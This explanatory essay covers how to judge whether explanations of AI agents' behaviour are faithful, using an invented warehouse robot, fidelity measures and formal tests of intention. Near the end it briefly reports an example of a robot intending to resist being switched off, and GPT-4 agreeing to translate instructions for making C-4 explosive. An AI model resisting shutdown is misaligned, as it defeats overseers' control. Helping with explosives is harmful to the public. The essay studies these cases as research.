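# Faithful explanations of AI agents: what they must be true of, how to measure it, and what attributing intentions implies

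## Agents, policies and what it means to explain them

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Examples include software that plays a video game, the controller of a driverless car, and a language model that works through a task in a web browser. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can tell why a car braked by reading those numbers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such choices. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the policy, and plausible if people find it convincing. Producing a faithful explanation is much harder than producing just any explanation, because a plausible one can be false.

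### A robot and its charger

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An invented example of an agent is a warehouse robot that carries crates from the shelves to a packing table and sometimes drives to its charger. It resembles the can-collecting robot that Sutton and Barto use as an example in *Reinforcement Learning*.

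A state is a description of the robot's situation at one moment, such as battery at 15 per cent, in aisle 4, carrying nothing, 230 minutes since it last left the charger. An action is something the robot can do next, such as fetch a crate, drive to the charger, dock or wait. The policy gives the probability of each action a in each state s, written P(a | s). In the state above, it might give 0.9 to driving to the charger and 0.1 to fetching another crate. What happens after an action is also partly down to chance, since a pallet may be blocking the aisle. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent does a in s. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions: in aisle 4 at 15 per cent, drive to the charger; at the charger at 13 per cent, dock.

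After each action the robot receives a numerical reward. Say it gets 1 for a delivered crate, −50 for running flat in the middle of the floor, and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward over time, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal description, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The description doesn't include the policy because the agent has to learn it.

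This robot will learn to charge even though charging earns it no reward. Suppose that when its battery is at 15 per cent, fetching one more crate succeeds seven times in ten and strands the robot the other three. The expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−50) = −14.3. Driving to the charger earns 0 and leaves the robot able to earn more later. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a cooking game, where agents learned to put onions in the pot even though only delivered soup scored. In a teaching example from the University of Auckland, by contrast, a robot earns 100 points for connecting to the charger and 0 for everything else. A robot trained that way could make exactly the same trips to the charger as this one, so we cannot tell from the trips alone what the designer rewarded.

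### Cause and purpose

Two natural answers to why the robot left aisle 4 are that its battery was low and that it went to recharge. The first answers what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "how come?" question, and the second answers a "what for?" question. Miller (2017) repeats Dennett's example in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Planets are round because of physics, and their roundness serves no purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer had a use for round ones. The distinction goes back to Aristotle, for whom a pen contains ink both because somebody filled it and because pens are for writing.

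When behaviour looks deliberate, people usually want an explanation by purpose, which some papers call telic or teleological. A cook explains putting a pot on the hob by saying that they are making pasta, not that the pot was full and the hob free. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and also reports, from the psychologist Bertram Malle's studies, that about three in four explanations of intentional action give the actor's reasons: what the actor wanted and how the action would help. The rest either cite earlier causes (the designers penalised running flat) or explain what allowed the action to succeed (the corridor was clear).

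"The battery was low" and "to recharge" are different explanations of why a robot went to its charging bay, and one can be true when the other is false. Suppose that every battery used in training was new, and that a new battery falls to a fifth of its charge about four hours after leaving the charger. The network could have learned to respond to the charge reading or to the minutes since the last charge, and as long as the batteries stay new, both policies send the robot off at the same moments. If the network responds to the time, "the battery was low" is false as a cause, but "to recharge" is still a fair account of where the trip leads. Conversely, "the battery was low" can be true and "to recharge" false if the robot responds to the charge reading but heads for the bay only because training rewarded standing there, whether or not the power was on.

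A question about causes also needs a contrast to have a definite answer. Miller's review emphasizes that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Low charge explains why the robot drove to the charger rather than fetching a crate, but not why it chose the north charger over the south one.

### How much an explanation covers, and what it has to look at

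Researchers call an explanation of one decision, such as "the battery was low", local, and an explanation of the whole policy, such as "the robot drives to the charger whenever the charge falls below a fifth", global. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of actions. The global claim is easier to refute because any trip in the log can count against it. Explanations by purpose fit neither category neatly. Saying that the robot turned into the corridor in order to recharge implies something about what it will do several moves later, which requires knowing how the policy behaves in states the robot has not reached yet. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, adds a further level, the agent's priorities, using the example of a driverless car that gives up a lane change to avoid a collision.

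Methods also differ in what they require access to. Some need the network itself, its numbers and internal signals. Others need the reward function, or the designer's breakdown of the task into parts. Still others need only recordings of states and actions, so that an outsider can apply them to an agent whose owner discloses nothing. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues work with recordings for this reason, and point out that auditors who cannot do so depend on the developer's goodwill. (A designer can also avoid the problem by building a policy that people can read from the start, such as a small decision tree.)

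Recordings contain only what happened. If no robot ever carried a worn battery, recordings can't separate the charge reading's effect on the policy from the clock's. Somebody has to change one of them and run the policy again. In their 2025 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Without further assumptions, their method provides no information about courses of action that the agent never took while they observed it.

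### Grice's maxims

In 1975 the philosopher of language Paul Grice proposed that people who talk in order to cooperate follow four maxims: quality, quantity, relation and manner. *Explainable AI* (2017) treats explaining as a kind of conversation and holds that explanations, whether spoken or visual, should follow the same maxims. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024) turn the maxims into properties that one might measure.

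| Maxim | Grice's advice to a speaker | Property of an explanation | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Assert only what you believe and have evidence for | Reliability: it is correct and fits the agent's behaviour | The charge reading, and no clock, sent the robot off |
| Manner | Be clear and orderly | Interpretability: the receiver can understand and use it | A floor manager can follow it |
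| Quantity | Give as much as the exchange needs and no more | Length | "To recharge", with the voltage log kept for anyone who asks |
| Relation | Be relevant | Relevance | The battery, and not the history of the charging bay |

They focus on reliability and interpretability. Interpretability depends on the receiver of the explanation, but reliability depends only on the sender, because a claim about the policy is equally true whoever receives it.

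Grice's maxim of quality concerns what a speaker believes. A program that prints "battery low" believes nothing in the ordinary sense, so when the maxim is applied to programs, the sincerity requirement no longer applies and only truth and evidence remain. Some adaptations drop these too. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing the answers of language models, scores quality by whether a response appears genuine and reliable in style, and warns that its maxims do not assess factual correctness. That is close to plausibility, which reliability is supposed to guard against, so a reader who sees a high "quality" score should check whether it measures reliability or plausibility. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) raises a different concern, that Grice had two cooperating humans in mind, and adds maxims of benevolence and transparency for conversations with machines. The assumption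 of cooperation matters for explanations too, since a company that explains its own product has an interest in the answer.

Reliability and interpretability can conflict. The most reliable explanation of the robot would be a full breakdown of its code, which is useless to the floor manager, while the most interpretable might be a simple story that misleads. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues present this as a trade-off, and in practice it often is one, but a short explanation can still be true. "It usually goes to the charger below a fifth" leaves out the exceptions and is true, though it would be false without "usually". Follow-up questions also ease the conflict, because each answer can be short and people can ask for more detail if they want it. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, a preprint by Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024), describes an imagined cleaning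 agent that moves up and, when asked why, answers only that it wanted a sponge. Asked further, it adds that it believes the sponges are up there, and then that it can see one.

### What explanations are for

How much falsehood we can tolerate in an explanation depends on its use. The Barcelona group takes four uses from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada. Explanations justify behaviour to people who are owed an account of it. They help people find faults and keep control, which for an engineer mostly means debugging. They help improve the agent by revealing actions that make no sense. People can also use them to find out what the agent has learned about its task.

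Now suppose the robot returns to its charger every four hours, but everyone believes it returns when its charge falls to a fifth. Its battery ages and the robot gets stranded. The technician replaces the charge sensor, and the next week it gets stranded again. An engineer who wants fewer trips to the charger fits larger batteries, and the robot still returns every four hours. A second warehouse copies the "charge at a fifth" rule into its own fleet because it thinks the first robot proved that the rule works, though that robot never followed it. The false explanation undermines debugging, improvement and learning, but in the first two cases the failure is visible.

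Justification differs because nothing happens afterwards to expose a false explanation. The floor manager asks why the robot left in the middle of the rush, is falsely told that the battery was low, and is satisfied. Miller separates a justification (why a decision was good) from an explanation of how the system reached it. He admits that where the aim is trust, a less likely but more convincing story might sometimes serve better than the true cause, and adds that the explainer and the receiver then want different things. The manager trusts the robot without understanding it, whereas *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) finds that the literature commonly assumes that people trust what they understand. The false story succeeds if justification means winning acceptance. But the Barcelona group's version of the list takes it to mean holding somebody accountable, and for that purpose the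 false story does its worst damage, since no failed repair will correct it.

The charge-reading explanation is still useful to a forklift driver who only wants to know when the robot will cross the corridor, although its predictions may be wrong once someone fits an old battery.

### Three requirements

To serve all these uses, an explanation in terms of what the agent was trying to achieve must be true of the policy, and people must be able to measure whether it is true. They must also be able to attribute an intention to the agent without claiming that it is conscious.

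It is an open question whether a true and usable explanation always exists. Montese raises it for agents that contain language models, arguing that because these models learn to predict the next piece of text, it is harder to trace a reliable causal path from input to output. Measurement matters because people so readily read purposes into movement. Somebody who watches a cleaning robot stop work and leave will conclude that it has gone to recharge, a guess that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use as an example of one that may be wrong. A single trip is only anecdotal evidence for the guess, but with a thousand recorded trips one can count how often the robot docked.

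The literature is unsettled about the third requirement, sometimes within one research group. In their preprint, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues grant that AI systems have no intentions, because they have no consciousness or subjective experience, but still recommend explaining them by their intentions. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, the group holds that the burden of justifying such attributions can be ignored because people make them all the time. In the 2025 paper, the question is instead whether an attribution is useful, reliable and interpretable. This is the better position, because the fact that people constantly attribute intentions is no evidence that they do it well.

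This reflects a disagreement about what an intention is. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) treats an intention as a part of the agent's mental state that drives behaviour by committing the agent to its desires, and counts behaviour as explicable when the observer understands that intention correctly. On this view, an observer could predict every trip to the charger and still be wrong about the intention. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that deceive one another, attributes a goal to an agent because the goal, guessed from the first half of a run, helps to forecast the second half. It makes no claim about mental states, but still acknowledges that one often cannot establish whether an agent did something intentionally.

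## What makes an explanation faithful to a policy

Researchers who call an explanation of the robot faithful may mean that it is right about the trips to the charger or about the reasons for them, and they often don't say which. The usual starting point is an opinion piece about language software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed the tests that researchers were using and set out what those tests assume. They warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, by which they mean accuracy about the reasoning process behind a model's prediction.

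### Convincing, useful and false

Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge, because the defendant's sentence can depend on it.

An explanation can be useful and false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words on which a model based its answer. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong, regardless of how the model decided. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their performance improves.

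They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since anyone able to judge whether the explanation was correct would already understand the model. Nor should it rely on correct answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining too. If a faulty sensor reads 12 per cent when a robot's battery is really at 70, "The charge reading was low" is still a faithful explanation of the robot's trip. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for science, where a faithful description of a model is not yet evidence about the phenomenon that the model predicts.

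Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to test models that are supposed to be readable by design. Many people once treated attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word when processing another, as a ready-made explanation. Later tests cast doubt on this view, and *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) still uses attention as its cautionary example.

### What the tests assume

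Nobody can directly compare an explanation with the reasoning it is meant to describe, so every test of faithfulness relies on a substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these substitutes and left it to later work to determine whether they are true.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It justifies the most common test of faithfulness, which treats the explanation as a small model and checks whether it makes the same decisions as the original. Under this assumption, a method is also unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree.

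The assumption now looks doubtful. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to report whether a string of bits had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 were right every time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer, by copying the units' activity from a run on a different input and checking whether the output changed to match that run. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. All 30 may still use the same method and merely spread it over different numbers of units, but judging that requires a level of detail at which two mechanisms count as the same, and the assumption doesn't specify one.

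According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This implies that explanations of similar cases should be similar, which is usually right. But a robot might leave for the charger at 21 per cent battery because its shift is ending, and at 19 per cent because the battery is low. A method that reported both causes correctly would fail a test based on this assumption.

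The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Feature attributions, which score each part of the input, rely on this assumption. It fails for a robot that goes to charge only if its battery is low and it is carrying nothing, since neither condition alone is enough to send it there.

The result of a faithfulness test is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because different proxies may capture different aspects of it.

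### A matter of degree

When Jacovi and Goldberg wrote, researchers studying faithfulness typically found a case where an explanation method failed and declared the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive. An explanation only approximates the reasoning it describes and must differ from it on some inputs, so anyone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for a way to judge whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input.

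In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already argued against settling for less than full faithfulness. She points out that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the model either. This is a good objection to a bare percentage, but it is much weaker once we know where the explanations fail. A technician who knows only that an explanation is right in 98 per cent of decisions cannot tell whether it is right about today's. If she knows that it is right whenever the battery is new, she knows when to stop relying on it. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal about regions of the input is therefore the more valuable of their two.

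### Right actions, wrong mechanism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is mechanistically faithful (the paper's term is "explanatorily faithful") to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's internal activity, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs.

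An explanation can reproduce most of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, where age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. Because of this correlation, an imitation of a model that forecasts arrests could use the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. The imitation would match most of the model's forecasts but wrongly describe the model as using race.

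An explanation can match a network's outputs closely and still misdescribe how the network computes them. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) studied a network whose mechanism he knew exactly because he had chosen it. The network computes the absolute value of each number it receives as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Olah then trained a transcoder, a simplified replacement that learns to reproduce a layer's output while keeping few of its units active. When one particular input made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit that recognised that input and produced its answer directly. The original network has no such unit. Olah presents the result as a preliminary note to be taken with low confidence, but the example is easy to follow, and one counterexample is enough to show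 that matching outputs does not guarantee matching mechanisms.

A second toy case is starker because the imitation makes no errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* starts from a hand-built network that takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. The network first checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then checks whether both are true. The trained imitation gave the right output for all sixteen possible inputs, but in one step, with what amounts to a lookup table. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that the network's second step does nothing, although the real network no longer gives the right answer when that step is removed. Training had rewarded accuracy and few active units, and the lookup table used fewer active units.

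People disagree about whether a faithful explanation must describe how a policy produces its outputs or only predict them correctly. In a discussion of an earlier version posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Someone replied that two programs can multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input will tell them apart. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that Jacovi and Goldberg's framework gives too little operational detail. It defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which is in effect the commenter's view.

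The commenter's view holds for many disputes about an agent's mechanism, which turn out to be about behaviour in states that nobody has tried yet. For instance, testing an agent with a worn battery can show whether it relies on the charge reading or the clock. Other disputes can't be settled by observing behaviour alone. The commenter and colleagues built two networks with identical input–output behaviour at a fixed delay but different internal wiring, and proved that no number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The difference in wiring can matter to an engineer who plans to retrain or repair the network, because two policies that agree today may respond differently when someone alters their parts.

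A mechanistically faithful explanation can still be a poor guide to what the policy will do if it is incomplete. For example, "The network uses the charge reading" may be true, but a reader couldn't work out from it whether the robot charges at 20 per cent or at 5.

### Fidelity, and fidelity on which states

Fidelity is the standard measure of behavioural faithfulness. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes it as the extent to which a readable model accurately imitates the opaque one. For an agent, let p be the original policy, q a surrogate policy that someone has built from the explanation, and d a probability distribution over states. Then

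F(d) = P( q(s) = p(s) ), with s drawn from d.

The formula needs each policy to pick one action per state. Suppose the robot's policy drives to the charger with probability 0.9 and fetches a crate with probability 0.1. If we draw one action at random from this policy and another from an exact copy, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a perfect surrogate would score 82 per cent. Comparing the most probable actions avoids this problem, but it treats a policy that chooses charging with probability 0.9 the same as one that chooses it with probability 0.51.

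Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the preferred actions of game-playing agents in this way and call the measure "agreement". They built surrogates out of feature attributions, roughly by counting each object on the screen as a vote for the move its attributions most favour. The best surrogate agreed with the agent on 68 per cent of frames in a Pac-Man game given as a grid of objects, and the best ones for games given as images agreed on between 34 and 46 per cent. All the frames came from matches that the agents themselves played, which is a choice of d that is easy to overlook because it doesn't have to be stated.

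In an invented example, a warehouse robot either goes to charge or takes the next job each time it finishes one, and a log records 1,000 of these decisions. The jobs happened to follow a fixed round in which the last job always ended beside the charger with the battery low, and all the others ended far from the charger with plenty of charge. One explanation is "it charges when the battery is low", and another is "it charges when it is near the charger". The two make the same prediction in every logged state, so both match the robot in 980 states and miss the same 20, when it took a rush order instead of charging.

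An engineer edits 40 states so that the battery is low and the charger is at the far end of the building, then runs the policy on them. The robot goes to charge in 38 of them.

| States | "When the battery is low" | "When near the charger" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logged | 980 (98%) | 980 (98%) |
| 40 edited | 38 (95%) | 2 (5%) |
| All 1,040 pooled | 1,018 (97.9%) | 982 (94.4%) |
| Logged and edited, weighted equally | 96.5% | 51.5% |

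If the edited states have weight w in d, the gap between the two scores is 0.90 × w. At w = 0 the gap disappears, and no number of extra logged decisions of the same kind would restore it, because states that d leaves out cannot affect the score. Pooling the two sets barely helps, since the false explanation still scores 94.4 per cent. Forty states is a small sample, but it is enough to distinguish the two rules here, because the 95 per cent intervals run from about 83 to 99 per cent for one and from about 1 to 17 per cent for the other. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives general bounds on how many samples such estimates need.

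The edited states rule out proximity, but they may not establish that the charge reading is the cause. If the engineer took logged low-battery states and changed only the robot's position, the four-hour clock stayed the same, and a robot that follows the clock would also have left 38 times. She also has to vary the clock to tell whether the robot follows it or the charge reading.

Edits should be limited to combinations that the environment allows. Chen and colleagues warn that random changes can produce impossible states, such as a robot that is docked and in aisle 4 at once, and what a policy does in those states tells us little about what it does elsewhere. A fidelity score can't be interpreted without its d, and the right d depends on what people will use the explanation for. The forklift driver needs a d that covers ordinary working days, while an inspector who worries about stranded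 robots needs one that covers low batteries and long corridors, even if these are rare.

### Other things a score can measure

Even with d fixed, fidelity counts every mismatch as equally bad. Another measure is how much the reward changes when the surrogate controls the robot instead of the policy. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the policy in 990 of 1,000 decisions and, in the other ten, fetches one more crate at 15 per cent charge. By the odds in the first section, each of those errors lowers the expected reward by 14.3 points, so the surrogate does far worse than the policy, by 143 points in all, despite its 99 per cent fidelity. A surrogate that always picks the south charger where the robot picks the north one could earn the same reward while disagreeing on every charging trip. The surveys treat fidelity and reward as separate measures for this reason. Saulières, for instance, reports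 them separately when comparing decision trees that imitate agents. Researchers have also measured reward differences on policy graphs.

An explanation in words usually implies predictions about what the agent will do in only some states. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in separating precision, whether those predictions come true, from generality, how much of the agent's behaviour the explanation covers. "When it is beside the charger at 5 per cent, it charges" might be right in all 40 states where it applies but cover only 4 per cent of the log. "It keeps the crates moving" covers nearly everything and is often wrong. A high precision score therefore partly reflects caution, and Kim and colleagues warn that an explanation made up of a few simple statements may face easier tests than one that describes a broad policy.

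An explanation is complete if it names everything that the decision depended on. Two common measures of completeness are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score for its decision drops after removing the features that the explanation names, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is how much the score drops after keeping only those features, so a small drop is good.

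Say that the robot's policy gives charging a probability of 0.9 and the explanation names the charge reading alone. If the robot also has a voltmeter, and either instrument is enough to send it off, then keeping only the charge reading leaves the probability at 0.9, which is perfect sufficiency. Removing the charge reading also leaves it at 0.9, because the voltmeter takes over, so comprehensiveness is zero. For the robot that charges only when its battery is low and its hands are empty, the results reverse. Removing the charge reading cuts the probability to, say, 0.1, which is good comprehensiveness, but keeping it without the information about the crate also gives 0.1, which is poor sufficiency. (*Removing* a reading also has to mean something definite, such as replacing it with an average value, and the choice can change the result.)

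*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) considers these two measures and a third, which checks whether importance scores predict how the output changes under random disturbances. It proves that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) had already collected several other measures called faithfulness, including one that checks whether the features an explanation treats as unimportant really are unimportant.

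For Shanklin and colleagues, an explanation is faithful when its claim about the model is correct, but a list of important features doesn't determine what that claim is. The list could mean that the decision depended on those features or that they were enough to produce it. They therefore don't think that one measure of faithfulness is right and the others are mistaken. Scoring faithfulness requires choosing which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable result, and how to combine the results. Their argument covers explanations that score or select features for a single prediction. It seems to apply to agents too, since "because the battery was low" has the same ambiguity.

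### Is only the whole network faithful?

An old objection implies that seeking faithful explanations is pointless. As Rudin states it, an explanation that was completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. On this view, any explanation shorter than the network distorts it, and calling some distortions more faithful than others only makes them sound better.

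A copy of the network is faithful to it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which treats interpretations as simplified versions of a circuit, counts the circuit as an interpretation of itself, though "not very useful". Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain why such a copy isn't useful, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, by what algorithm, and in what physical form. We already know nearly everything about a neural network at the lowest level, and the floor manager's question is about the higher two.

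The better reply to Rudin is that a claim can be true without covering everything, as with the short answers in the first section. This also limits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that some error is inevitable, because leaving information out guarantees error only if the explanation is supposed to represent the entire reasoning process. Rudin's objection still applies when someone presents a surrogate as the policy itself, or says the policy acted "because" of a rule that merely matches its outputs.

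American credit law specifies in advance what an explanation must get right. A lender that refuses an application must state the principal reasons. As Shanklin and colleagues recount, the official interpretation doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the notice must include every principal one. A notice can therefore meet the standard without disclosing any weights, but not if it replaces the real factor with a harmless one.

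Someone could abuse this reply by waiting for the test results and then choosing a question that the explanation answers well. The near-charger rule, for example, does very well if the question is what would have predicted last month's log. Researchers therefore have to publish the question, the level of detail and the distribution of states before anyone computes a score. For "it went there to recharge", the question is what the trip was for, and a log in which the charger always worked is a poor choice of states. Useful states include a charger with its power off and a second charger that works.

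## Formal tests of whether an agent has a goal or an intention

Before checking whether the robot drove to the bay in order to recharge, we have to decide what would make that true. The usual starting point is *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), in which the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intending something involves commitment as well as desire. A person can want to visit Rome for years without deciding to go. Once they intend to fly there on Friday, they stop weighing it up, work out how to reach the airport and turn down invitations that clash.

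The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put this into formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their central notion is a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

- it has chosen that p should be true later,
- it believes that p is false now, and
- it will keep the goal at least until it believes that p has come about or that p never will.

Intending an action is, roughly, having a persistent goal of doing it knowingly.

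An outside observer can check some of this. If someone blocks the corridor, a robot with a persistent goal of recharging should look for another route, and if someone fits a full battery, it should go back to work. The robot's beliefs are harder to check. A robot that keeps driving to a dead charger may not have detected the power cut, or it may never have had the goal of recharging. Persistent movement also doesn't establish commitment in Bratman's sense, which requires the robot to store a decision and resist reconsidering it. A policy that chooses an action afresh in every state stores no such decision, but it will keep heading for the charger as long as the battery is low.

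*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) deals with commitment by treating the whole policy as the agent's choice, so its later actions are already settled. This is convenient, but it makes commitment true by definition, so no experiment could show that an agent lacks it.

### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would sit there just the same in a pipe too wide for it to block. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of "agent".

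The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The floor is icy, so three times in four the mouse goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its earlier choice depended on where that choice would lead.

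The same method separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter delivers the cheese regardless of where the mouse stands. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat trained policies the same way. If someone rewires the charging bays to drain batteries, a robot whose network no longer learns will generally keep driving to them, although retraining would produce a robot that stayed away. On this account, the agent is the training process. This captures part of what people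 mean when they say the robot goes to the bays to recharge, since it wouldn't have learned to go there if charging hadn't helped. The account is less useful to a technician whose trained robot keeps driving to bays that drain it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and the goals they serve under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must also be able to alter how each variable in the model depends on its causes. Under weaker conditions, the procedure may mistake other things for decisions.

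### The guaranteed-outcome test

Ward and colleagues start from a system that is already choosing actions and ask which of the results it was after. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other action at least as good for it. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends their growth. In symbols, where U is the agent's expected utility, the condition is

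U(chosen action) ≤ U(alternative action, with the outcome guaranteed).

The robot at 15 per cent charge illustrates this. Its charger gives off waste heat, so every trip fills the battery and warms the floor of the bay. As before, fetching another crate has an expected reward of −14.3, and driving to the charger earns 0. Suppose somebody promises to swap in a full battery before the robot can run flat. Fetching the crate then earns 1 without risk, so the robot no longer has a reason to drive to the charger. If somebody instead installs a heater under the bay, the expected rewards stay the same and driving to the charger is still the better choice.

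| Guaranteed outcome | Reward for fetching a crate | Reward for driving to the charger | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.3 | 0 | Charger |
| Full battery | 1 | 0 | Crate |
| Warm floor | −14.3 | 0 | Charger |

(The table leaves out later earnings. They are the same for both actions when the battery is guaranteed, and otherwise favour the charger even more.)

The robot therefore intends to recharge, and warming the floor is a side effect. This could not be inferred from the log of trips, because the robot recharges and warms the floor every time it docks.

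Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that intends an outcome also intends the steps necessary to reach it. In their example, a robot that must get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off in order to fetch coffee intends all three. The definition interests people who worry about AI safety because the robot can intend to resist being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

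Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, and she also ends up on a mailing list. Guaranteeing only one of the benefits might not change her mind. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action as good. The mailing list is not in the set because guaranteeing the benefits is enough without it.

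Calling something a side effect doesn't settle who is responsible for it. The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what somebody directly intends. A person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Ward and colleagues set out to define only direct intent.

Their main definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utility, which outsiders usually don't know. They therefore add a behavioural version, in which the agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when someone fixes that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

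The behavioural version is stricter about the robot that leaves every four hours by the clock. If a technician fits a full battery just as it sets off, it will carry on to the charger anyway. By this test, the policy doesn't intend to recharge, although "to recharge" fairly describes where its trips lead. A robot that responds to the charge reading would turn back and pass the test. On a loose interpretation, a thermostat would pass too, because it stays off if somebody has already lit a fire. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better the system can be described as rational.

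They also tried it on GPT-4, a language model, by stating in the prompt that the outcome was already guaranteed. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, the model had intended to get him medical help. In another demonstration, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and carried on if the user said "apple" instead.

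The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. This difficulty applies to language models in general, because the only way to tell a model that an outcome is guaranteed is to change its input, and the new words can affect its answer for other reasons.

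### Goals as predictions

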